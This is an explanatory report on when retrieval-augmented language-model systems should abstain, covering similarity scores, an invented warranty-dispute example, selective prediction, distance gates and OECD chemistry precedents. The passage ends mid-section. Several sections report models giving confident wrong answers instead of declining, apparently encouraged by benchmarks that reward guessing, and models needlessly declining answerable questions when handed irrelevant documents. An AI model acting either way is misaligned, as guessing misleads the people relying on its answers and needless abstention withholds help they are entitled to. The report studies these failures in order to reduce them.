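# When a language-model system should decline to predict because its retrieved evidence does not fit the case

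## How a system predicts from retrieved cases, and what it means to abstain

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it has little information about one company's past disputes or one clinic's records, so builders often add a search step that finds similar documents or past cases and passes them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

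The search returns its closest matches even when they are irrelevant, and a model given irrelevant material can still write a fluent, confident answer. A system can guard against this by abstaining, which means withholding a prediction because it lacks support. Support can be missing in more than one way, so deciding when to abstain takes some care.

The *case* is the question, request or situation the system has to make a prediction about. The *store* is the fixed collection of documents or past cases that the system searches. A *precedent* is a past case from the store, consisting of its facts and recorded outcome.

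### From a case to a prediction

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described the basic method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested it on questions that could be answered from Wikipedia. Before any case arrives, an embedding model converts each item in the store into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word pieces and computed an embedding for each.

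When a case arrives, the system converts it into a list of the same length. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, tells its users to embed queries and documents with the same model, because positions in one model's space mean nothing in another's. (Lewis and colleagues used a matched pair of encoders, one for questions and one for passages.) The system then measures how closely the case's embedding $q$ points in the same direction as each stored embedding $d$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

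$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, a case at (3, 4) and a stored item at (4, 3) give a numerator of 12 + 12 = 24. Both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second item at (4, −3) gives a numerator of 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity is 0 and the system ranks it far lower. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, used embeddings of 1,024 numbers and first scaled them to length 1 so that the numerator alone gives the cosine.

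The system keeps the *k* most similar items, where *k* is a number the builder chooses. Lewis and colleagues trained with *k* set to 5 and to 10. They joined each retrieved passage to the question, had the model compute the probability of an answer from each pairing, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the closer passages. Many builders now paste all *k* items into one prompt above the question and have the model write an answer.

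### Why the search always returns something

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for language models, formally defines the retrieved set as the *k* items with the highest cosine similarity to the query. The definition sets no minimum similarity, so any store with at least *k* items returns *k* of them, whatever the query is about.

Elastic's *Build approximate kNN search queries* warns that the search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", however far away they are. A user can accidentally get only irrelevant documents by applying a filter that removes every relevant one, because the search then fills its *k* places from what remains.

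In the original method, the next step also discards the information that the match is poor. Lewis and colleagues weight the retrieved passages by the exponentials of their scores and treat the weights as a probability distribution, so only the differences between scores affect the relative weights. Five passages that all score 0.52 get the same weights as five that all score 0.86, so the weights don't show whether the whole set is weak.

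Some search engines can be set to return nothing when no item is close enough to the query. Elasticsearch has an optional setting for minimum similarity. In an example from its documentation, a search returns nothing because the only document that passes the filter is at a distance of 41.4 from the query, and the user has set the limit at 36. OpenSearch (2024), an open-source search engine, added "radial search", which returns only the items within a set distance or above a set score.

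The floor is hard to choose because similarity scores vary with the embedding model. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, found average similarities for the best relevant passage of 0.81 to 0.85 with one model and 0.43 to 0.60 with another, so a similarity of 0.52 is poor under the first and ordinary under the second. A more basic problem, which Tatar and Şener point out, is that similarity is a signal for ranking documents, and a document can rank high without containing evidence on the question.

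Adjusting *k* also has little effect. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of abstention in retrieval-based systems, raising *k* from 5 to 10 lowered the average rate of correct abstention across eight models from 52.4% to 49.9% and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 70.4% to 72.2%. The rate of correct abstention was low at both settings.

### An invented example: warranty disputes

Suppose a retailer builds a system that predicts whether a disputed warranty claim will be upheld. The system, its data and its numbers are invented. It stores past decisions about household appliances. It receives three new claims, and for each one it retrieves the five most similar decisions and prompts a language model to predict the outcome from them.

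| Claim | Top similarity | Relation to the store |
|---|---|---|
| Failed door seal on a washing machine in a home | 0.86 | Fits |
| Failed door seal on the same machine in a laundrette | 0.84 | Near miss |
| Battery fire in an electric scooter | 0.52 | Out of domain |

In the dispute over the home washing machine, all five precedents concern door seals on household machines. Four claimants won, and the fifth lost because he reported the fault after the warranty had run out. The new claimant reported hers in month 14 of a two-year warranty, so the precedents clearly support a prediction of "upheld", and that is how the dispute ends.

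The laundrette claim retrieves the same five precedents because its wording is almost the same. But this claim will fail because the warranty covers only household use. None of the five precedents mentions business use, so a model that follows them will wrongly predict "upheld". This is a *near miss*, a case whose wording closely resembles stored material but which differs from it in a way that decides the outcome.

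The scooter claim is *out of domain*, meaning that the store contains nothing of the relevant kind and so cannot support an answer. The search still returns five decisions, including one about a tumble dryer that overheated and one about a cordless vacuum cleaner with a dead battery.

### Three reasons to abstain

The scooter claim is out of domain, which is the plainest reason to abstain. The reason for abstaining on the laundrette claim is insufficient evidence. Its five precedents concern the right machine, part and kind of warranty, but they are all about homes and leave open the one point that matters for a laundrette. *Sufficient context* is retrieved material that supports a plausible, definite answer to the question, and these precedents do not provide it.

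A system can also have everything it needs and still get the answer wrong. Suppose the model misreads the dates in the home washing-machine claim, concludes that month 14 falls outside the warranty, and drafts "rejected". The case fits the store and the precedents settle it, but the system would do better to withhold the draft because the model's answer is probably wrong. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, describe how current models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they cannot solve. They also distinguish between judging an answer after the model has drafted it and predicting, before it drafts anything, whether it will succeed.

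The three reasons partly overlap. An out-of-domain case always lacks sufficient evidence, but an in-domain case can lack it too. The laundrette claim is an example, and a check for unfamiliar subject matter would miss it. A model can also have sufficient evidence and still answer wrongly, as the misread dates show. Because a warranty claim has only two possible outcomes, a model without evidence will often guess the scooter claim correctly. Models sometimes answer correctly without retrieved evidence even when guessing is much harder. On one set of real search questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it, drawing on what the model had learned in training.

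Estimating whether an answer is correct, as the third reason requires, can be useful, but it cannot replace checking the evidence, even when the answer is probably right. An estimate that relies on the model's own confidence inherits the overestimation that Yang and colleagues describe, and it's likely to be least trustworthy on unfamiliar cases. Many predictions also have to rest on something a person can inspect. A claimant who asks why the system predicts she will lose should get more than a correct guess and five irrelevant decisions.

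The reasons also need different fixes. The retailer can fix the scooter problem by adding scooter decisions to the store. The laundrette case needs the warranty's terms of use, or one precedent about a business customer. If the model misreads dates, the retailer needs a better model or a second check on the draft, and more precedents would probably not help.

### Abstaining is different from refusing

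Systems also decline to answer because a policy forbids it, which can look the same from the outside as declining because the evidence does not support an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a detector for out-of-domain questions, but it also distinguishes these two reasons by treating whether the store can support an answer and whether the system is permitted to give one as independent questions.

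The home washing-machine claim is permitted and the stored cases support a prediction, so the system answers. The scooter claim is permitted but lacks support, so the system abstains or sends the claimant elsewhere. If someone asks whether a made-up story about the door seal would get a claim upheld, the system refuses because the retailer's policy forbids helping with fraud, even though the stored cases could support a good prediction. If the made-up story concerned a scooter fire, the system would abstain for lack of support and could also flag the request. The laundrette claim belongs with the scooter claim because the stored cases cannot support an answer, even though the topic is familiar.

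A filter for harmful requests therefore does not help the scooter claimant, whose question is harmless, and more precedents would not make the fraud request one that the system should answer.

Published work doesn't always make this distinction. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the word for any refusal to answer and groups the reasons under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. It puts irrelevant and insufficient context under the query, probable error under the model's knowledge, and policy refusals under human values. Readers comparing abstention rates across papers should check which of these each paper counts. This report does not count policy refusals as abstentions.

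### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers call prediction with an option to abstain *selective prediction*. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, give the standard definition. The system is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ maps each case $x$ to a prediction $f(x)$. The selector $g$ maps each case to 1 or 0, where 1 means answer and 0 means abstain. In a deployed system the component that plays the part of $g$ is the *gate*. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

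$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x) = 1)$$

$$\text{selective risk} = E[\,\ell(f(x), y) \mid g(x) = 1\,]$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ is the loss, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and with this loss, selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

A gate usually computes a *score* for each case and compares it with a threshold. Salem and colleagues use a score that measures uncertainty, so their system answers when the score is at or below the threshold. A gate that uses similarity instead answers when the score is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the warranty system answers the home claim correctly and the laundrette claim wrongly, and abstains on the scooter, for a coverage of 2/3 and a selective risk of 1/2. At 0.85 it answers only the home claim, so coverage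 falls to 1/3 and selective risk to 0. It is easy to improve either number while ignoring the other. A gate that always abstains has a coverage of 0, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to average over.

The selector allows only yes or no, but real replies don't always fit either. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question. A builder has to decide whether "probably upheld, though I can't be sure" is a prediction or an abstention. For the warranty system it is a prediction, because a claimant would act on it.

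Gates make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is an answer to a case on which the system should have abstained. A *needless abstention* is an abstention on a case the system would have answered correctly. Suppose a reviewer marks whether the store supports an answer to each of 100 past disputes, and the retailer then runs those disputes through the system.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
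|---|---|---|---|
| Store supports an answer (70 cases) | 57 | 3 | 10 |
| Store does not support an answer (30 cases) | 4 | 8 | 18 |

The system answers 72 of the 100 cases, so coverage is 72%. Eleven of those answers are wrong, which makes the selective risk 11/72, or about 15%. The reviewer marked 30 cases as unsupported, and the system answered 12 of them, a false acceptance rate of 40%. Four of those 12 answers happened to be right. Wen and colleagues' stricter layout counts every answer to a case that called for abstention as an error, so these four also count as wrong. The total rises to 15 of 72 and the error rate to about 21%, although the system's behaviour is the same.

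To count needless abstentions, somebody has to check what the model would have predicted on the ten supported cases where the gate stopped it. If nine of those predictions would have been right, nine of the abstentions were needless. The count leaves out unsupported cases, such as the scooter, because losing a lucky guess there matters little. Wen and colleagues' measure of over-abstention omits this check and would count all ten.

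Raising the threshold tends to reduce false acceptances but increase needless abstentions, and the right balance depends on how serious each mistake is. But sometimes no threshold handles every case correctly. Suppose a fourth claim concerns another door seal in another home, but the claimant describes the fault in such unusual words that its top similarity is only 0.83. The precedents settle this claim as well as they settle the first, yet it scores below the laundrette claim, which scores 0.84. A gate that uses only similarity must therefore either answer the laundrette claim or abstain on this one.

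## Why models answer when the retrieved cases do not fit

Without a gate, the warranty system sends the language model the scooter claim, five decisions about household appliances, and an instruction to make a prediction. The model could reply that the decisions don't help, but it often predicts anyway. One reason is that the outcomes of retrieved cases bias its decision towards the same outcomes. Another is probably that developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Irrelevant documents can also make a model decline questions it could have answered.

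### How recorded outcomes move a decision

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how past cases affect decisions on refund and claim requests. The model received a written policy, a request and three precedents, and had to reply APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. It was told to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, so the precedents had no authority of their own.

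The main experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Best Buy's return policy and Apple's limited warranty. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without being given precedents, and the researchers kept the 65 requests that it approved in some runs but not all.

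For each of the 65 requests, the same researcher wrote six near-copies by changing between one and five details. Under the policy, the facts of three called for approval and those of the other three for denial. DeepSeek received one set of three at a time as precedents, with the outcomes all recorded as APPROVE, all recorded as DENY, or left out. This separates the effect of a precedent's outcome from that of its facts. DeepSeek decided every request six times in each condition.

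One refund request came from a Steam customer who had bought a co-operative game nine days earlier, played it for three hours, and then lost its advertised online mode to an update. The policy guarantees a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to Steam's discretion. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when three precedents were recorded as DENY, and in all six when the same three were recorded as APPROVE. In one of those approvals, its stated reason cited "similar past cases".

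Approval rates across all 65 requests were as follows. Without precedents, the rate was 55.1%.

| Outcome recorded on the precedents | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the outcomes from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 38.5 percentage points in the left column and 44.9 in the right, an average of 41.7 (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). On the same requests, the effect was 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of requests, under six invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a paired run.

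The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. When the precedents were shown without outcomes, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points. The cause may be contrast, since a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to three customers who played for less than two.

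That could be a sensible correction if the comparison exposed a real weakness in the request. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The push lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests they would approve, about as much as the 23.3 points on requests they would deny. Approval was also lower when the precedents had correct outcomes, at 44.1% and 28.7%, compared with the 55.1% that DeepSeek reached with no precedents.

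Wrong outcomes in the stored cases make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues also built a store of past cases under the invented policies and reversed a quarter of the outcomes at random. This shifted decisions on borderline requests by 18.3 points in the direction of the errors, and by 40.2 points when the reversed cases were the ones the search ranked highest. When a model re-decided each retrieved case from its facts, the remaining shift was between −2.0 and 9.8 points. However, the re-deciding model also makes mistakes. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those mistakes, re-deciding removed an estimated 31% to 50% of the shift, short of their goal of 70%.

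### When the precedents come from a different request

All of these precedents were close matches. To compare them with poorer matches, a separate run with DeepSeek gave each request the near-copies written for a different request under the same policy.

| Change in approval | Near-copies of the request | Near-copies of a different request |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes switched from DENY to APPROVE | +42.7 points | +9.0 points |
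| Facts that support approval instead of denial | −29.0 points | −22.3 points |

The precedents' outcomes lost about four-fifths of their effect, and the interval around the remaining 9 points runs from 0.0 to 16.5, so the true effect could be close to zero. The precedents' facts kept most of their effect, so less similar precedents can still move a decision a good deal even when their outcomes have little effect. The 9-point figure may not be typical. In another experiment, on the invented policies, switching the outcomes of clear-cut precedents that were not copies of the request moved approval by 15 to 23 points.

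The experiment always gave the Steam request Steam precedents, so it did not test an out-of-domain store. The request is more like the laundrette claim than the scooter claim. With unrelated precedents, the effects might shrink further, but they might also grow, because the model in the experiment always had a written policy to decide from and the warranty predictor has only its precedents.

The result also depends on which requests were tested. The 65 were close calls for DeepSeek. On 72 others, most of which it had always approved or always denied, switching the outcomes of a different request's precedents changed the approval rate by only 4.0 percentage points. Because the model had to choose APPROVE or DENY, the experiment can't show whether it would have abstained if it could. When the search tool reported that it found no similar cases, DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests, about the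 same as the 55.6% it approved without search in that run.

### Irrelevant documents cause wrong answers and needless abstentions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied models that could decline to answer. They used short factual questions, most of which a single document can answer. They first sampled each model's answers repeatedly to find which questions it could usually answer from its own knowledge. They then supplied documents that were either all irrelevant or included a relevant one. The irrelevant documents were hard to dismiss because they resembled the question in wording and meaning.

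The table gives results per 100 questions for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, calculated from the rates that the researchers report.

| Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Ten irrelevant | 11 | 53 | 36 |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant | 86 | 14 | 0 |

When given ten irrelevant documents, the model declined far more often, but its wrong answers fell only from 57 to 53, while its right answers fell from 40 to 11. Its accuracy on the questions it answered dropped from 41.1% to 16.8%. It also declined 35.5% of the questions it could usually answer from its own knowledge, compared with none when it had no documents.

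Whether those 36 abstentions are needless depends on the system's purpose. An assistant that may answer from the model's general knowledge loses something useful by abstaining. A warranty predictor that must base its predictions on precedents should decline whenever all ten retrieved precedents are irrelevant. For that system, the 36 abstentions are correct and all 64 answers are false acceptances, including the 11 that happened to be right.

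Irrelevant documents also made the model's confidence less informative. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the agreement among them as the measure of confidence. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where 0 is perfect. On English questions with a Llama model from Meta, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant documents and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. So a gate that relies on this kind of confidence is likely to work worst when the documents don't fit.

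These are small models, and the questions are simpler than a warranty dispute. Small models can also decline when they have the evidence they need. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined failures on questions where the model had a passage containing the answer. Refusals or hedged replies made up 24% of the failures for a model with 7 billion parameters, 7% for one with 3 billion, and 20% for one with 1.5 billion, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

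### How often models abstain on their own

An experiment in *Cartridges++* (2026) comes closer to the scooter claim. It gave a model one document and asked 50 questions about unrelated documents from the same field, with a prompt that never mentioned abstaining. The model abstained on 36% to 98% of the questions when it had the full document, no document, or a version shortened by discarding parts of the model's stored working data. When it had the document as a "Cartridge", a compressed memory, it abstained on at most 10%. The gap remained between methods with nearly equal accuracy. A builder who sees a model abstain sensibly in one set-up should therefore test it again after changing how it receives documents.

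Stronger models don't reliably abstain either. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked information needed for an answer. A model may note in its reasoning that something is missing and still give a definite answer. These questions didn't involve retrieval, but *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites earlier work by Joren and colleagues in which models often answered when the retrieved text was insufficient.

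The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this on small models, pairing each question with several versions of a set of five passages. In one version the evidence was missing, and in another a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in a passage. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an explicit instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

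This suggests that an instruction might be enough for the warranty system to handle the scooter claim. An instruction is less promising for the laundrette claim, whose precedents are accurate but misleading.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that the usual way of scoring models makes guessing a better strategy than declining to answer. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

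Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Under that scoring, the expected score of guessing is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

and abstaining scores 0, so the guess wins. The same holds for any guess with some chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected score becomes

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and abstaining wins. The two options break even when the penalty is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points.

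Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has a positive expected score only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The 30% guess fares as follows.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the 30% guess | Better choice |
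|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because these tests still reward guessing when a search finds no clear answer.

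OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

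A later paper by the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from fixing the problem. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the version that gave fewer wrong answers.

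### Newer models under a penalty for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, which lowers a model's score for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

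Scores have risen a lot since then. In a ranking published after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis put that model first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The company has revised the test in the meantime, so the comparison with 2025 is rough.

The most accurate models are still not always the best at abstaining when they don't know the answer. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but placed third once errors counted against it. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a listed rate of 4%, so a frontier model can have a low rate. But in an earlier ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines almost every question it can't answer. Like selective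 risk, the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the model answers.

The test supplies no documents, so it doesn't measure what these models do with retrieved cases that don't fit. A model that abstains well on the test could still follow five irrelevant precedents.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The errors begin before scoring. Kalai and colleagues trace many of them to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly describes scoring as amplifying errors that have other sources.

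*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to training on human ratings as a rival explanation for why models sound so sure, since raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. It also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every possible input. That proof is less of a problem for the incentive argument because a system doesn't have to answer every input. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else.

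Scoring cannot fully explain when models answer, because they also decline, sometimes far too often. Qwen declined a third of its questions when it received irrelevant documents, perhaps because training had taught it to stay close to the supplied text. The link between public benchmarks and a particular model's behaviour is also mostly inferred from how developers choose between versions. There is better evidence that rewards during training matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

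The incentive to guess also depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that even a random guess has a positive expected score on a multiple-choice test, while guessing on an open question improves the expected score only if the model has some information about the answer. A warranty dispute resembles a multiple-choice question with two options. If the retailer judges its system by the share of disputes it predicts correctly, a random guess on the scooter claim scores half a point on average and an abstention scores nothing. A version with no gate would then tend to score higher than one that abstains whenever it should.

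## Measuring how far a case lies from the stored material

A gate can act before the language model receives any input. The simplest kind measures how far the new case lies from the stored material and abstains when the distance is too great. It uses embeddings that the search needs anyway, so it adds almost no time or cost.

### How to build a distance gate

The builder first needs examples of normal cases, so a reviewer picks past cases that the store can support. For the retailer, these might be 200 settled claims about household appliances. None of these claims should be in the store, because a stored claim would match itself with a similarity of 1 and make new claims look poorly matched by comparison.

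The builder then embeds the 200 claims with the embedding model the search uses, scores each one against the store, and picks a cut-off that lets most of them through. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested checks of this kind with the language model RoBERTa and followed the common convention of passing 95%, though the best figure depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

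When a new case arrives, the gate computes its score in the same way and applies the cut-off. The builder has to recompute the cut-off after changing the embedding model or adding a lot of material to the store.

### Four scores

In the formulas below, $q$ is the embedding of the new case and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the embeddings of the stored items, all scaled to length 1. The easiest score to compute is the top similarity, the cosine between the case and the closest stored item:

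$$s_{\text{top}}(q) = \max_i \cos(q, d_i)$$

This score is fragile because it depends on a single item. If someone misfiled one scooter decision among the appliance decisions, every similar scooter claim would get a high score.

The distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour avoids this problem because several stored items have to be close:

$$s_k(q) = \lVert q - d_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $d_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest stored item, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. A larger value means a worse fit, so the gate allows an answer when the value is at or below the cut-off. For embeddings of length 1, distance and cosine similarity can each be computed from the other, since $\lVert q - d \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(q, d)$. A similarity of 0.86 is a distance of 0.53, and a similarity of 0.52 is a distance of 0.98.

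The Mahalanobis distance compares the case with the average of the stored material and uses the material's own spread as the unit of measurement:

$$s_M(q) = \sqrt{(q - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q - \mu)}$$

The average embedding is $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the stored embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, which varied independently with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02. A case that differs from the average by 0.10 in only the first number has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.10/0.10 = 1, which is ordinary. A case that differs by 0.10 in only the second number has a distance of 0.10/0.02 = 5, which is very unusual, although both cases are the same straight-line distance from the average. If the stored material has known classes, Uppaal and colleagues compute the distance to each class's average and take the smallest.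 The method assumes that the embeddings form roughly bell-shaped clouds, which may not be true of real embeddings.

The last score uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the stored embeddings vary most. The builder keeps *m* of these directions and measures distance in the smaller space:

$$s_{\text{PCA}}(q) = \min_i \lVert Vq - Vd_i \rVert$$

The rows of the matrix $V$ are the *m* directions. Using these directions makes the gate faster, and people can sometimes interpret them. In one store about COVID-19 vaccines, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a direction on which questions about who is eligible for the vaccine scored highest.

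But PCA can also erase a difference. In the two-number example, keeping only the direction with the most variation would put the second case at distance 0 from the average, although its Mahalanobis distance is 5. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore tried two ways of choosing directions. One keeps those with the most variation. The other starts with the 200 directions with the most variation, runs a statistical test on example queries from inside and outside the domain, and keeps the directions that best separate the two groups.

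*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes other scores that builders can use. One compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. Others use a classifier's confidence or the disagreement among several models.

### Why a similarity of 0.7 means nothing on its own

Typical similarities vary with the embedding model. In an extreme example, Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa to embed posts from a collection of online newsgroups, then averaged the embeddings for each topic. The averages for different topics were about 1.5 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.9997). After one round of training RoBERTa to classify the posts by topic, they were about 91 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.02). A similarity of 0.7 would therefore be far below the typical similarity between topics under the original model, but far above it under the retrained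 model.

How close the best match is also depends on what the store contains. A new washing-machine claim will probably have a very close match in a store of thousands of washing-machine decisions, while an equally well-supported claim is likely to have a looser one in a store with only a few decisions on each of a hundred products.

The builder can make a score interpretable by comparing it with the scores of the *N* reference cases:

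$$r(q) = \frac{\text{number of reference cases with } s_{\text{top}} \le s_{\text{top}}(q)}{N}$$

Suppose only 2 of the retailer's 200 reference claims have a top similarity of 0.70 or less. A new claim at 0.70 then has $r = 0.01$, so it fits worse than almost any claim the store can support. Under another embedding model, 120 of the same 200 claims might score 0.70 or less, and a new claim at 0.70 would then have $r = 0.60$ and fit better than most.

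### An older version of the problem in chemistry

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem long before retrieval-augmented generation. Chemists use (quantitative) structure-activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs, to predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. The models are based on the assumption that similar structures behave similarly, but they will produce a number for any structure.

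In 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what information should accompany a model that regulators consider using. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items, including "a defined domain of applicability". The model checklist in the assessment framework from OECD (2023) still includes this item.

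The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) defines this domain as the range of structures and responses within which a model predicts with a given reliability. Its example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If chemists build the model from ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is too light and octanol too heavy, so both are outside the domain even though they belong to the same chemical family.

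Models with several inputs need more elaborate methods. The guidance describes most of the ones that retrieval gates now use, including Mahalanobis distance, principal components and density estimates. One common measure is *leverage*, which is how far a chemical lies from the centre of the data used to build the model. The usual warning level is $3p/n$, where $n$ is the number of chemicals in those data and $p$ is the number of inputs plus one. In the guidance's example, a fish-toxicity model has one input and 86 chemicals, so the warning level is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07. Two of the eight new chemicals tested exceeded it.

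Chemists often measure the raw similarity of two molecules by how much their fragments overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the guidance, this score also depends on the list of fragments used, so two chemicals that score 0.8 with one list may not be similar at all with another.

In chemistry, too, a compound can be close to the centre of the data and still fall outside the domain. Esters of a common type have a mild narcotic effect on aquatic organisms, and adding a halogen atom to a plain hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how the hydrocarbon acts. But a halogen atom at one particular position in such an ester makes the molecule react with large molecules in the organism, and its toxicity rises drastically. The OECD warns that no statistical method based on physicochemical properties can reliably detect such cases.

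One proposed remedy is a series of four checks. The first two compare the chemical's properties with the model's range and then compare structures. The third is for the reactive groups that cause the effect, and the fourth is for whether the body would turn the chemical into something else. Predictions are more reliable for chemicals that pass all four, but fewer chemicals pass. A retrieval system faces the same trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

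### Sixteen domains and one hostile crowd

Distance gates work very well when the outside material is clearly different. Uppaal and colleagues treated the newsgroup posts as in-domain, set the cut-off to pass 95% of them, and then tested texts from seven other collections, including film reviews and picture captions. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour gates both rejected essentially all texts from six of the collections and passed less than 2% of those from the seventh.

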